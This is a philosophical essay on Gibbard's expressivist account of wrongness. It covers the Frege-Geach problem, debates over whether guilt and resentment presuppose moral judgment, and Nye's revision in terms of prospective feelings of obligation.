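"Ann did wrong" fits only the pair in which Ann was lazy and the norms are strict. Someone who accepts the sentence rules out the other three pairs, so she takes a position on both what happened and how to feel about it. Someone who says "Ann did nothing wrong" rules out only that first pair. He might think that Ann was in hospital, or that missing an appointment is never a reason for guilt, or he might not know which of these is right.

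Suppose that Ann's friend accepts the strict norms and is 80 percent sure that she was lazy. He has ruled out both pairs with easygoing norms, so he gives 80 percent of his confidence to the remaining pair in which Ann was lazy and 20 percent to the one in which she was in hospital. He should say that Ann probably did wrong. He can also say without hedging that if she was lazy, she did wrong, because his only doubt is about the facts. If he learns that she was in hospital, he should say that she did nothing wrong, although his norms have not changed.

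Another friend may be just as sure that Ann was lazy but accept the easygoing norms. This friend should say that Ann did nothing wrong, and finding out more about where Ann was would not change her mind, because she disagrees with the first friend only about what to feel.

It is harder to say what someone should think if he is also unsure about the norms. If he could be 50 percent confident in the strict norms, and his doubts about the facts and the norms were independent, he should be 40 percent confident that Ann did wrong. But if accepting a norm means avowing it and tending to be guided by it, it is not obvious what being half confident in one means. In 2022 Gibbard discussed the related question of how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. He doubted that formal decision theory could help much, because people would need answers to their basic questions before they could apply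 it. He recommended treating one's thoughts as a good philosophy teacher treats a student's, by trying out ideas and looking for conflicts between them.

The model can also represent excuses. Suppose Ann missed the appointment because her father had died the day before and she forgot what day it was. The strict norms might not require her to feel guilty, in which case a model based on Gibbard's first formula would imply that she did nothing wrong. Under the repaired formula, she did wrong if the norms would require guilt for forgetting an appointment without an excuse, even though she is not to blame.

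Gibbard uses pairs of possible facts and possible norms, rather than a separate list of each, because a person can learn that an act was wrong without learning why. Suppose a friend you trust tells you that Ann did wrong when she missed an appointment. You know that she was either lazy or had a slight cold, but you don't know which, or whether a slight cold is a good enough reason to stay at home. If you believe your friend, you can rule out the combination in which Ann had a cold and a cold is a good enough reason. You still can't rule out either explanation of her absence, or either view about colds. Two separate lists would therefore contain the same explanations and views as before, and would leave out what you had learned.

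### Moral claims inside longer sentences

The model also gives Gibbard an answer to the Frege-Geach problem about moral words in conditional sentences. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, explains that it arises for any view on which what a speaker does with a sentence, such as expressing an attitude, explains the sentence's content. Consider a short argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
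3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The facts make no difference to this argument in Gibbard's model, so we need to consider only four systems of norms: one forbids both lying and getting your brother to lie, one forbids only lying, one forbids only getting your brother to lie, and one forbids neither. A person who accepts the conditional rules out the system that forbids only lying, but she can still accept any of the other three, including the one that forbids neither. If she also accepts that lying is wrong, she rules out the two systems that permit it. Only the system that forbids both remains, and the conclusion holds on that system. "Wrong" has the same meaning throughout, because in each sentence it helps determine which pairs of facts and norms the speaker rules out.

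Sinnott-Armstrong gives the same explanation for an argument about killing and paying someone else to kill. He accepts that it "works as far as it goes", but doubts whether anything in it is expressivist. He imagines a parallel account of causation, in which believing that a spark caused a fire means ruling out various combinations of causal laws and other facts. This would explain why arguments about causes are valid, and a philosopher who thinks that causes are part of the world could accept all of it. Similarly, someone who believes in moral facts could accept Gibbard's pairs.

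According to Sinnott-Armstrong, only two parts of the 1990 theory are still distinctively expressivist. The first is that accepting a norm involves a tendency to be guided by it, which his example of the unreported betting income is meant to refute. The second is that moral judgments are neither true nor false, which prevents Gibbard from saying that inconsistent moral judgments are bad because they cannot all be true. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that Gibbard solves some of the traditional problems only by in effect giving up expressivism.

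He is right that the model shows how moral judgments fit together but not what kind of state a moral judgment is. But Gibbard never meant the model to explain that, and his expressivism lies instead in his account of what it is to rule out a system of norms. To explain what it is to believe that a spark caused a fire, one would expect to mention sparks and causes. To explain what it is to think that guilt is apt, Gibbard mentions avowing norms and being guided by them, but no fact that guilt is apt. Many expressivists now speak of moral truth and belief, and the philosopher James Dreier has proposed that this kind of difference in explanation still separates them from their rivals. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, argues that Dreier's proposal is almost correct.

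This reply works only if accepting a norm is different from having a belief about a moral fact, so it depends on Gibbard's claims about normative governance. If people can fully accept a norm that never influences them, Sinnott-Armstrong's objection stands.

Gibbard can now call moral judgments true, but doing so is chiefly a way of agreeing with them, so it does not explain what is wrong with inconsistency. Sinnott-Armstrong criticizes the explanation that inconsistent people lose the benefits of discussion, and the model suggests a better one. Someone who accepts both premises about lying and rejects the conclusion has ruled out every combination of facts and norms, so her views give her no consistent guidance about whether to let her brother lie. This is a fault even if nobody notices it, as with Sinnott-Armstrong's inconsistent boss.

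Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks that Gibbard overlooks mixed theories, on which a moral judgment both expresses a state of mind and describes a moral fact. A mixed theorist could accept nearly everything Gibbard says about norms and add that "wrong" stands for a property. In 2022 Gibbard comes quite close to this. He says that if the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, then being right and producing the most happiness are the same property. But he thinks that to call them the same property is to make a moral claim, which people can dispute without misunderstanding the word "right". He still holds that there are no specifically moral properties, only ordinary properties that people can pick out in moral terms. A mixed theorist who accepted this would have little left to dispute with him.

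### Having no opinion and thinking an act not wrong

Dreier, who has also examined the logic, admires Gibbard's model but has pressed expressivists to explain the difference between being undecided and being indifferent. Suppose Ben has not made up his mind whether Ann should feel guilty for missing the appointment out of laziness. Carla has thought about it and concluded that Ann may feel guilty or not, as she likes. Neither accepts a norm that requires guilt, but Carla thinks Ann did nothing wrong, while Ben has no opinion.

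The model easily represents the difference between Carla, who has ruled out the strict norms, and Ben, who has not. But an expressivist also has to say what state of mind Carla is in. It must involve more than failing to accept the strict norms, because Ben fails to accept them too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* treats this kind of puzzle about negation as one sign of a deeper problem behind Geach's original worry. *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* accepts that expressivists can let the meaning of a complex sentence depend on the meanings of its parts, but adds that they still have to explain in detail how this works, and "not" is about as simple a test as they could have.

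Gibbard's best answer relies on his 2022 wording in terms of permitting, requiring and forbidding. Carla permits herself not to feel guilty in the case of being Ann. Ben neither permits nor forbids this, so their states of mind differ. Carla also disagrees with anyone who requires guilt in that case, whereas Ben doesn't yet disagree with anybody.

A weakness of this answer is that Gibbard has to assume that permitting a feeling's absence conflicts with requiring the feeling. Conflicts between plans are familiar, and *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, by Schroeter and Schroeter, treats consistency in planning as the key to Gibbard's later solution of the Frege-Geach problem. But a permission is not a plan, and Carla has not decided to do anything. A philosopher who believes in moral facts can say that "wrong" and "not wrong" conflict because they cannot both be true of the same act. Gibbard can say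 this too, but for him it only repeats that the two judgments disagree.

The assumption is still fairly small. Someone who requires herself to feel guilty and also permits herself not to has given herself contradictory instructions, and it is hard to see what more she would need explained to notice the conflict. Other noncognitivists, the broader group that includes expressivists, would rather change the theory of meaning. *Advice for Noncognitivists* recommends a dynamic approach, which explains a sentence's meaning by how accepting it changes a person's state of mind, and argues that this gives a satisfying account of "not" and "or".

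## Can guilt and resentment be described without using the idea of wrongness?

Gibbard explains the judgment that an act is wrong in terms of guilt and resentment, so he needs to describe these feelings without using the idea of wrongness. Many philosophers would say he can't, because they take guilt to be the painful feeling of having done wrong. Portmore, for instance, describes it as the unpleasant experience of appreciating one's apparent culpability for wrongdoing. Zhao, in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, collects similar remarks from John Rawls, Martha Nussbaum and others, and observes that philosophers often treat this view of guilt as too obvious to need an argument.

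Suppose they are right, and the guilt of the man who read his friend's letters contains the thought "I did wrong". Suppose also that a feeling is apt when the thought it contains is true, as fear of a snake is apt when the snake is dangerous. Then "guilt is apt for reading the letters" just means that reading them was wrong. Gibbard's formula would explain "It was wrong to read the letters" by a sentence that means the same thing.

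Gibbard explains aptness in terms of accepted norms rather than true thoughts, but his account is still circular if guilt includes thinking that one's act was wrong. To think an act wrong would then be to accept norms for a state that itself includes thinking the act wrong, which doesn't explain what that thought is. So Gibbard has to deny that guilt includes this thought.

Mason mentions philosophers, such as John McDowell and David Wiggins, who accept a circle of this kind and deny that it is vicious, because two ideas can help explain each other even if neither is more basic. Gibbard can't accept this answer because he wants to explain moral judgment in terms that a psychologist could use without making any moral judgments.

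### D'Arms and Jacobson's dilemma

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in "Expressivism, Morality, and the Emotions" (1994) that Gibbard's account faces a problem whether or not guilt contains a moral thought. If it does, the account is circular. If it doesn't, guilt may be apt even when nobody has done anything wrong. In Harold's summary, Gibbard cannot both define guilt without mentioning a moral attitude and rule out the possibility that someone judges an act right but thinks it rational to feel guilty about it.

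A daughter might leave the family farm to study medicine and think she was right to go. She might also think it makes sense to feel guilty, because her aging parents now do her share of the work. She doesn't seem confused. But she would be contradicting herself if calling an act wrong only meant thinking that it makes sense to feel guilty about it.

If guilt always contained the thought "I did wrong", the daughter could not consistently think her guilt apt while thinking that she did nothing wrong. Gibbard removes that thought from his account of guilt to avoid circularity, so he needs another way to connect apt guilt with wrongdoing.

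### Guilt as a feeling that placates anger

In the seventh chapter of *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Gibbard identifies guilt and anger by what typically causes them, how people express them and what they tend to make people do. Fear is the easiest feeling to describe this way. Sudden noises and large approaching animals cause it, it shows in a person's face, and it makes people freeze or run. A rabbit can be afraid without having a concept of danger. Similarly, injuries and insults cause anger, which shows in a glare or a raised voice and makes people want to hit back.

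Guilt is harder to describe. Meriste (2025), in *The Emotion of Guilt*, points out that it has no bodily symptoms as marked as the racing heart of fear. Gibbard identifies guilt largely by its role in placating anger. If one of two hunters takes more than his share of a deer, the other gets angry. The first hunter feels bad about it, admits what he did and brings back some of the meat, and the anger dies down before anyone is hurt. This description uses ideas of anger, food and injury, but it doesn't require either hunter to have the idea of wrongness.

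On this account, people had feelings that worked together in this way before they made moral judgments. They could then discuss when to have these feelings, and calling an act wrong means taking a position in that discussion.

Frightened people also placate anger, so placating anger is not enough to identify guilt. A clerk who is afraid of a violent employer may apologize and offer to work on Sunday. If the employer dies, the clerk will stop being afraid and will no longer want to make anything up to him. Guilt toward a friend can continue after the friend dies, and the man in the study can feel it although his friend never finds out about the letters and is never angry. Gibbard can say that guilt usually placates anger and that this explains why people have it, even though sometimes there is nobody to placate. He would still have to say how guilt differs from fear when both lead to an apology.

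### Guilt about a broken lamp

A recalcitrant emotion is a feeling that persists even though the person judges it not apt. In an example from Nye, someone knocks over and breaks a friend's lamp. He was as careful as anyone could ask, and he thinks he did nothing wrong, but he still feels guilty.

If guilt contained the judgment "I did wrong", this person would hold two contradictory judgments. According to Nye, he would then normally be inclined to draw conflicting conclusions about similar accidents, and would have conflicting views about whether he deserves reproach and whether something is wrong with him for feeling guilty. But he can feel guilty without any of this. He would tell anyone else who had broken a lamp in the same way not to worry, and he thinks his own guilt makes no sense. D'Arms and Jacobson make the same point about people who are afraid of flying. They know that driving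 to the airport is more dangerous, and they don't worry when their friends fly.

Some philosophers respond that guilt contains something weaker than a judgment. Zhao's mother is afraid of snakes on television, although she knows they can't hurt her. One could say that the snake looks dangerous to her, just as one line in an optical illusion looks longer than the other even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a man raised in an Orthodox Jewish household who no longer believes in its dietary rules may feel guilty ordering a pork sandwich, because eating it still strikes him as wrong. Greenspan (1992), in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, defends a "nonjudgmentalist" account for people who feel guilty without believing that they are. As Meriste explains Greenspan's view, these people have the thought that they are responsible for a wrong, but they need not accept it.

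Nye replies that the person who broke the lamp need not even have the impression that he did wrong or deserves reproach. People normally treat their impressions as evidence, so if an act strikes someone as wrong, he will want an argument before he gives up the idea that it is. The person who broke the lamp may not need an argument to give up the idea that he did wrong.

The lamp example is good evidence that guilt does not require a moral judgment. It is weaker evidence against Greenspan, who could say that the thought involved in guilt need not affect a person's reasoning as Nye expects. But the less the thought affects reasoning, the harder it is to say why it is a thought about wrongdoing rather than just "I broke her lamp". Gibbard also asks anyone who thinks anger includes a moral judgment to explain what that judgment is. Philosophers who think wrongness can't be defined will decline,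 but then they can't object that Gibbard has explained too little.

### Mason on making amends

Mason identifies guilt by its aim, which lets him distinguish it from the clerk's fear. Fear aims at safety from something, so the clerk's fear has achieved its aim once his employer can no longer hurt him. Guilt aims at making amends by, for example, confessing, apologizing or offering compensation. Resentment and indignation aim at getting the offender to feel guilty and make amends, whereas a vengeful person would be satisfied to see him suffer. Mason admits that this is partly a stipulation, since he sets aside the "buyer's guilt" that people speak of after an extravagant purchase.

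An emotion's aim in this sense is more than a wish, because it tends to take over a person's attention and interrupt what he is doing. If the man in the study feels guilty, he keeps thinking about the letters and how he could put things right, and he finds it hard to concentrate on his work.

But if "making amends" means making up for a wrong, Mason's description of guilt still uses the idea of wrongness. He therefore describes amends by the damage they repair, without mentioning wrongness. Some of the damage is material, such as a torn envelope, and some is to trust, since the friend may no longer want to leave the man alone in his house. The act can also send the message that the friend's privacy, or the friend himself, is unimportant. When the man apologizes, he withdraws that message by showing that he does not stand by it.

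It does mention importance. A person who wants to withdraw such a message has to see his act as the kind that sends it, so Mason accepts that guilt and indignation may contain a thought about what matters. The account is not circular, because this thought is about value and not about anyone having done wrong.

D'Arms and Jacobson later raised a different problem for accounts of this kind. If a feeling contains a thought that we can understand on its own, we could define the moral word by that thought and leave out the feeling. Mason illustrates the problem with contempt. If contempt contains the thought that someone ranks low by an important standard, "contemptible" could simply mean "low by an important standard", and saying that contempt is apt would add nothing.

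Mason answers that the truth of the thought is only part of what makes a feeling apt. Someone may see correctly that a dog is slightly dangerous and yet be unable to think of anything else or to rest until it is out of sight. His fear is out of proportion even though his thought is true. So a feeling is apt only if its object also merits the attention and motivation that come with it. To call someone contemptible is to say that he ranks low and also that he merits being kept at a distance. And to call the man's reading of the letters wrong is to say that, if he had no excuse, it would merit a feeling that motivates him to repair the damage. Mason adds that we can't leave out the feeling and speak only of repair, because apologies and compensation restore trust largely by expressing guilt. If the man sent his friend a new lock and a polite note but plainly felt nothing, the friend would have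 less reason to think that he cared.

The account could still be circular because of resentment. D'Arms and Jacobson count guilt and anger among the emotions found in all cultures, but they think resentment and indignation are anger combined with a moral thought, much as homesickness is sadness combined with the thought of having left home. Mason replies with the case of Bianca, who resents Carl for not keeping in touch. Carl feels guilty about it, but he has only been a poor friend, and Bianca need not think he has done anything morally wrong. If resentment does not require the thought of wrongdoing, there is little reason to think indignation does, since it differs from resentment only in being felt on someone else's behalf or out of concern for something impersonal, such as a forest.

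### When guilt is apt and nobody did wrong

Carl's case helps Mason answer the charge of circularity, but it is also an example of what D'Arms and Jacobson warned about. It seems apt for Carl to feel guilty and for Bianca to resent him, so his neglect was wrong according to Gibbard's first formula.

Mason's solution relies mainly on indignation. Although Gibbard usually writes of "resentment", Mason points out that he meant impartial anger, which makes sense even for people with no stake in the matter. A stranger who heard that Carl had stopped calling would have no reason to be angry with him. Likewise, an outsider would hardly be indignant with the daughter who left the farm. But if Carl had dropped Bianca when she became seriously ill, an outsider might well be indignant, and would probably also say that Carl had treated her wrongly. The judgment that someone acted wrongly changes along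 with the judgment that indignation makes sense, as Gibbard's account predicts.

Guilt is common even where nobody has fallen short of any standard. When the writer Darin Strauss was eighteen, a classmate on a bicycle swerved across two lanes of traffic into the path of his car, and he hit and killed her. The police found that he was not at fault, and he did not think he was to blame, but he felt guilty for decades because he had killed someone. Zhao also describes a man whose car flipped over on an icy bridge. A firefighter trying to reach him fell through a gap in the roadway and died, and the man said he felt guilty as soon as he heard. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* also discusses people who feel guilty for what their group has done or for surviving when others did not.

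Philosophers who think that guilt contains a thought of wrongdoing can deny that these people feel guilt. Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for the feeling of a blameless truck driver who kills a child. But Zhao argues that agent-regret hurts in the same way as guilt and brings the same wish to compensate the people harmed, so calling it a different emotion seems artificial. The term also doesn't suit the man on the bridge, who was waiting for help and did nothing that led the firefighter to fall.

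They can also say that these people mistakenly see themselves as at fault, as Zhao's mother sees the snake as dangerous. This might be true of some drivers, who can always wonder whether they should have gone a little slower. Zhao thinks that illusions usually come from assumptions that are reliable in most cases, such as that a room is rectangular. It is hard to think of one that would make a man trapped in a wreck see himself as having done wrong. People also don't always experience such guilt as a mistake. Zhao quotes a woman who killed a motorcyclist when a gleam of light blinded her. Friends kept telling her it was only an accident, and she wondered why none of them understood that she had taken his life.

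Meriste concludes that such people see themselves as having contributed to a morally bad state of affairs. If Strauss had taken another road, his classmate would have lived. That thought is about what is bad rather than what he ought to have done, and he can endorse it after calm reflection. This makes his guilt unlike the guilt about the lamp, which the person feeling it thinks makes no sense. Meriste thinks that people who care mainly about whether acts are right or wrong may feel guilt only about wrongdoing, while people who start from what is good or bad in the world may also feel it about accidents.

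If Meriste is right, Gibbard cannot use her description of Strauss's guilt as it stands, because "morally bad" is a moral phrase. He would have to explain that phrase without appealing to guilt, or describe what troubles Strauss in ordinary terms, as a death in which he played a part. The second option seems possible, since Strauss himself said he was troubled that someone had been alive and was now dead because he had driven down a certain road.

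Cases like Strauss's also make it hard to say that guilt is only permissible, as Gibbard could about the careful driver. Many people would find it chilling if a driver killed a child and felt no guilt, which suggests they think he should feel it. Gibbard again has to rely on impartial anger. Nobody who knows the facts should be indignant with Strauss, so on Gibbard's account he did nothing wrong, even if his guilt is apt.

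A harder case would be a right act for which both guilt and impartial anger were apt. Suppose an official floods a valley to save a city downstream, and hundreds of people lose their homes. He may feel guilty, and the people of the valley may be furious. Darwall would say that nobody can coherently blame the official while accepting that he had sufficient reason to open the gates. On that view, blame involves a thought about reasons, which a description of blame only by its causes and effects leaves out. Gibbard could add this thought without circularity, because he explains reasons for action by norms for action, not by guilt. He also would not have to define "wrong" as "done without sufficient reason", a definition that would include merely foolish acts.

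Without that addition, Gibbard has to rely on people's judgments about the case, which are fairly favorable to him. An outsider who really thinks the official was right may pity the people of the valley and want him to compensate them, but she will probably not be indignant with him. If she is indignant and thinks she ought to be, it is natural to suspect that she believes he did something wrong after all.

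Gibbard has a better answer to D'Arms and Jacobson's charge of circularity than to their other objection. The lamp, the neglected friend and the accident suggest that people can feel guilty without thinking that they did wrong, and Mason's account of amends explains what guilt motivates them to do. But the same cases show that apt guilt is a poor guide to wrongdoing, and Gibbard can answer that objection only by relying mostly on impartial anger to distinguish wrong acts from others. This answer is plausible, but it fails if there is a clear case in which such anger is apt and the act was not wrong.

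### Does guilt have to be felt?

Gibbard identifies guilt without mentioning how it feels. Suppose the Martian who argued about how to share water later takes more than her share. She keeps thinking about what she did, cannot concentrate on other work, and is not at peace until she has repaired her neighbor's field and he trusts her again. Guilt produces this pattern in people. The Martian would show the pattern whatever her brain was made of, and the description leaves open whether any of it hurts.

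Mason considers whether his account leaves out the pain of guilt. He doubts that there is much more to how guilt feels than the thoughts involved, the way it holds attention, the unsatisfied urge to make amends and the accompanying bodily sensations. For example, the painful sense of being cut off from the person one has hurt may come partly from not having made amends yet. But he is writing about people, who are conscious of these things, so it does not follow that a being with the same pattern but no conscious experience would feel guilty.

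If the list of causes and effects defines guilt, then an unconscious being could have it. But the list could instead pick out a state that, in people, is also a painful experience, and then the experience might be essential to guilt. Portmore would not count a painless state as guilt, even if it led to the same apologies, because he holds that blameworthy people deserve to suffer and that guilt is the suffering they deserve.

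Either way, outward behavior is not enough to establish guilt. An online shop may send an apology and a voucher whenever a parcel is late, but nothing in its software keeps returning to the late parcel or drops other tasks because of it. Researchers looking for guilt in a being unlike us, including those studying the emotion-like states of language models, would have to find out what happens inside it between the deed and the apology. Researchers who study people, such as Meriste, rely heavily on self-reports because guilt has so few bodily signs. A being's report that it feels guilty is much weaker evidence if it could have learned to say so without having any such state.

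## Should the norms concern guilt after the act or a feeling of obligation before it?

Suppose the man in the study opens the drawer, sees the letters, thinks it would be wrong to read them, and shuts the drawer. He has done nothing to feel guilty about, and his friend has nothing to resent. On Gibbard's 1990 account, his judgment was still about guilt and resentment, the feelings that would be apt if he read the letters without an excuse. Nye objects that these feelings concern something a person has already done, whereas the judgment that an act would be wrong guides a decision the person still has to make.

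Gibbard partly recognized this in 1990, when he remarked that blame concerns acts already done, while wrongness concerns acts still being considered. He therefore wrote of standards for ruling out acts, but he still identified those standards by feelings that come after the act. Nye proposes identifying them by a feeling people have while deciding.

### Feeling obligated

In 1959, the philosopher Richard Brandt described the feeling of obligation as what you have when you see someone in trouble and feel that you "just can't" leave her. Mill wrote of a mass of feeling that people must break through to violate their own standard of right. Nye calls it a guilt-tinged aversion. It feels much like guilt, but it comes before the act, and motivation is part of it, so someone who feels obligated to stay with an injured stranger is already moved, to some degree, to stay.

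The aversion is to leaving her, not to the guilt that would follow. Nye imagines a pill that would prevent you from feeling guilty about leaving. If you only wanted to avoid guilt, you could take the pill and go. But the feeling that you just can't leave her gives you no motive to take it.

On Nye's analysis, to judge an act wrong is to judge that it is fitting, on balance, for the person to feel obligated not to do it. An act is required when it is wrong not to do it. A moral reason is a consideration that counts in favor of feeling obligated, such as the stranger's injury.

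"Fitting, on balance" has to mean that it would be unfitting not to feel obligated. A man who gives his life to save a younger stranger may aptly feel obligated to do it, but he could also aptly not feel obligated, so morality doesn't require the sacrifice. Most people never consider pushing their friends out of windows, and Nye thinks they need only be disposed to feel obligated not to if they were ever tempted. Gibbard's example is cutting an article out of a library's copy of a journal with a razor. To call this wrong is to say that one must feel obligated not to do it, at least if one might otherwise do it.

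This analysis would be circular if feeling obligated included the thought that the alternative is wrong. Nye replies that it need not include that thought, as he did about guilt in the case of the broken lamp. A woman may feel obligated to stay with an abusive partner while fully convinced that morality doesn't require it, and she may have no tendency to argue that other women in her position should stay.

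*Thoughts on 'Non-Consequentialism Demystified'* (2015), a blog post about a paper by Nye, Plunkett and Ku, raises a related worry. Being obligated to do something seems to explain why it is fitting to feel obligated, rather than the other way round. Fear is fitting when there is danger because fear, in effect, represents something as dangerous. It is hard to say what a feeling of obligation represents, unless it is only that this very feeling is fitting, which would be vacuous. The post grants that Nye and his coauthors don't strictly need their analysis to explain why acts are obligatory. Gibbard has a further answer, since he never explained aptness by what a feeling represents. On his view, it is apt to feel obligated to stay because the stranger is hurt and alone, and to think that these facts make the feeling apt is to accept norms for it.

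### From fitting feelings to reasons for acting

Nye uses the analysis to argue that people always have reason to do what morality requires. Applied to the injured stranger, the argument has four steps:

1. If morality requires you to stay, it is fitting for you to feel obligated to stay.
2. Being motivated to stay is an essential part of feeling obligated to stay.
3. Whatever makes a state of mind fitting also makes its essential parts fitting. So it is fitting for you to be motivated to stay.
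4. Whatever makes it fitting to be motivated to do something is a reason to do it. So you have a reason to stay.

The first step comes from Nye's analysis of "required", the second describes the feeling, and the third is a general principle about states of mind. Someone could accept these three steps and still ask what fitting motives have to do with reasons for acting. The fourth step is Nye's answer. He also considers it a conceptual truth, but he gives a separate argument for it. He argues that practical reasoning can change what people do only by changing what they intend, which it does by changing what they are motivated to do. So when people work out what to do, they are fundamentally working out which motives are fitting.

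The word "fitting" matters here because of a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A reliable mind reader will pay you now if you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The payment doesn't make the intention fitting, just as the millionaire's money doesn't make guilt about toast fitting. It also gives you no reason to drink the toxin once you have the money.

So far the argument shows only that you have some reason to stay. Nye adds two principles to show that this reason is conclusive, meaning that no other reasons are good enough to justify leaving. The first is that if you have conclusive reason to be more motivated to do one thing than anything else, you have conclusive reason to do it. The second, which he calls the contour thesis, is that if you must feel obligated to do something, you must also be more motivated to do it than anything else.

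Most motives don't obey the contour thesis. A danger to your health can mean you shouldn't eat a delicious cake, but it doesn't make it unfitting to want the cake. Nye thinks feeling obligated is different. If you can save someone's life only by breaking a promise to be across town, the reasons for breaking the promise also make it unfitting to feel obligated to keep it. So reasons to do something else, if they are strong enough, remove a moral requirement rather than outweigh it.

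This makes Nye's conclusion more modest than it sounds. He doesn't show that any particular act is required, or that keeping a promise always matters more than the burden of doing so. His argument is also neutral between moral theories. Some philosophers favor Kantian, contractarian or consequentialist theories partly because these seem to explain why anyone should be moral. If Nye is right, a moral theory doesn't have to explain this, which helps pluralists such as W. D. Ross, who recognized several basic duties without deriving them from a single aim.

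### Where a critic can resist

The third and fourth steps are less attractive when applied to anger. Being angry seems to involve wanting to hit back. If anger at an insult is fitting, they seem to imply that the insult gives you a reason to hit back, which many people would deny. Nye could reply that hitting back is not essential to anger. On Mason's account, resentment aims at getting the offender to feel guilty and make amends, and it is much easier to believe that fitting resentment gives someone a reason to seek that.

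*Thoughts on 'Non-Consequentialism Demystified'* raises a different problem for the fourth step. Suppose you could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing one man in front of it. Nye, Plunkett and Ku are inclined to think that you should not push him but should prefer that you do, because more people would live. They compare this to hoping that you will feel unwarranted anger when a demon will kill five people unless you do. According to the post, the comparison fails because a reason to want an emotion need not be a reason for the emotion, whereas on Nye's own principle a reason to want to push the man is a reason to push him.

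Nye and his coauthors distinguish wanting to do something from wanting it to be true that one does it, so they could say that the principle covers only the first kind of want. But someone who wants it to be true that he pushes the man can make it true by pushing him, and it would be odd if he had no reason to. They could instead allow that he has a reason to push, but say that his reasons not to are stronger. They would then have to explain why the lives that should settle his preference don't also settle what he should do. The problem is real, but it arises from combining the fourth step with the view that you shouldn't push the man. A consequentialist who thinks you should push him can accept the step.

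The contour thesis is the most doubtful part of the argument. Nye discusses a case adapted from D'Arms and Jacobson in which your mother dreads going into a nursing home, but you can't look after her and the burden on the rest of the family would be too great. You have most reason to put her in the home, yet it seems something would be wrong with you if you didn't feel obligated not to put her there. If that feeling is fitting, the contour thesis is false.

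Nye has two explanations of why the case seems to refute him. It may be bad of you not to feel obligated to keep her out of the home, even though that feeling isn't fitting. Or the fitting feeling may be compunction, which makes you hesitate and keep checking for another way, whereas feeling obligated is more like feeling that you can't do it at all. His fallback is that you should feel obligated not to put her in the home but even more strongly obligated to do it.

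Compunction does seem to be a different feeling. But if a feeling that survives good reasons to act against it always counts as compunction, no case could refute the contour thesis. Nye comes close to accepting this when he says that a feeling otherwise just like our feeling of obligation would not be that feeling if it could be fitting in the face of stronger reasons. This causes some trouble for Gibbard, who wants to identify the feelings in his theory by what causes them and what they make people do. Nye speculates that our idea of the feeling took this form because our ancestors' norms required the feeling only when they required no equally strong motive against it.

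Mason describes two further cases that are hard to treat as mere compunction. In one, from Susan Wolf, a mother hides her guilty son from the police, although an innocent man will go to prison in his place. In the other, from Bernard Williams, the painter Gauguin leaves his wife and children in poverty for Tahiti, where he produces brilliant work. Both seem to act wrongly, yet one can still ask whether they were justified, all things considered. Mason doesn't say that they were. But anyone who thinks that the mother acted wrongly and had sufficient reason to hide her son must reject the contour thesis or Nye's analysis of wrongness. The claim that she had some reason not to hide him is much safer and requires only the four steps.

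### How Gibbard changed his view

Nye already held in his 2009 University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, *Ethics, Fitting Attitudes, and Practical Reason*, that if an act is wrong, we should feel obligated not to do it. Gibbard co-chaired the dissertation committee, and Darwall was a member. Gibbard recalls that Nye pointed out the problem to him some time before 2022, and that he then began to define wrongness by prospective feelings of "guilt-laden aversion". In his 2022 "Reply to Commentators", he replaces that phrase with Nye's, saying that feelings of obligation do even better. In 1990 he had thought he was following Mill and Brandt, and he now notes that Nye has found signs of the new view in both.

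One advantage of the change is that the definition no longer mentions excuses. Gibbard can define wrongness first and then say that an excuse is whatever keeps a person from being to blame for doing wrong.

The new definition also helps with accidents such as Darin Strauss's. Gibbard no longer has to rely on impartial anger to explain why Strauss did nothing wrong. He can ask what Strauss should have felt beforehand, and nobody thinks Strauss should have felt obligated not to drive down that road. Nye would also deny that Strauss's guilt was fitting, since he thinks it incoherent to call guilt fitting when it wasn't fitting to feel obligated beforehand. That seems too strong, because people who understand exactly what happened can think his guilt made sense.

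Gibbard's change of view also affects how closely moral judgment is tied to motivation. Feeling obligated motivates a person, but someone can think he must feel obligated without feeling it. Sinnott-Armstrong's man with the unreported betting income might be like this. Gibbard now allows for such a person, but suggests that his state of mind is contradictory, like that of someone who thinks everybody will die one day but he won't. Gibbard also suggests that perhaps nobody genuinely believes an act wrong without being guided at least toward feeling obligated not to do it. Sinnott-Armstrong could still object to that, but the new view requires something weaker than a motive to pay the tax.

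### Nye and Darwall on two cases

Darwall still defines wrongness by blame. He says in a note that one could add Nye's forward-looking attitude to the list of relevant feelings, but he doesn't build his account on it. For Darwall, blaming someone means addressing a demand to them and claiming the authority to make it, so wrongness is always connected with what people can demand of one another. Nye's definition doesn't require anyone else to demand anything. Gibbard comments that feeling obligated is a way of holding oneself accountable in advance.

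Nye and Darwall also answer the question "Why should I do what I'm obligated to do?" differently. Nye points to whatever makes the act obligatory, such as the stranger's injury. Darwall thinks the fact that you are obligated is a further reason. Nye claims that his account goes deeper than Darwall's because it derives the conclusive reasons from wrongness itself instead of from what blame presupposes.

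The two accounts agree that the mourner who insulted her friend did wrong, even if her grief makes guilt and anger inapt afterwards. Darwall reaches this verdict by asking whether guilt and anger would be apt after the same kind of outburst without an excuse. According to Nye, the mourner did wrong because, before she spoke, she should have felt obligated not to insult her friend. Nye's explanation is simpler because it doesn't require imagining the same outburst without the grief.

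Gibbard describes a harder case in which a father can save a group of people only by sacrificing his own daughter. He supposes that sacrificing her would be right, but also heroic. The father saves her, and the group dies. Gibbard thinks the father should have felt obligated not to save her but shouldn't feel guilty afterward, because nobody can demand that a father bring himself to sacrifice his daughter. He admits that he is "puzzled as to why" a feeling of obligation would be warranted when guilt is not. He suggests that people may have to be stricter with themselves before an act than after it.

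On Nye's analysis, the father did wrong even though guilt would be inapt, because he should have felt obligated not to save her. But if Gibbard also accepts the contour thesis, he has to say that the father had conclusive reason to let his daughter die. Someone who thinks that a father always has sufficient reason to save his child will conclude that this father did nothing wrong, and that feeling obligated not to save her would have been unfitting too.

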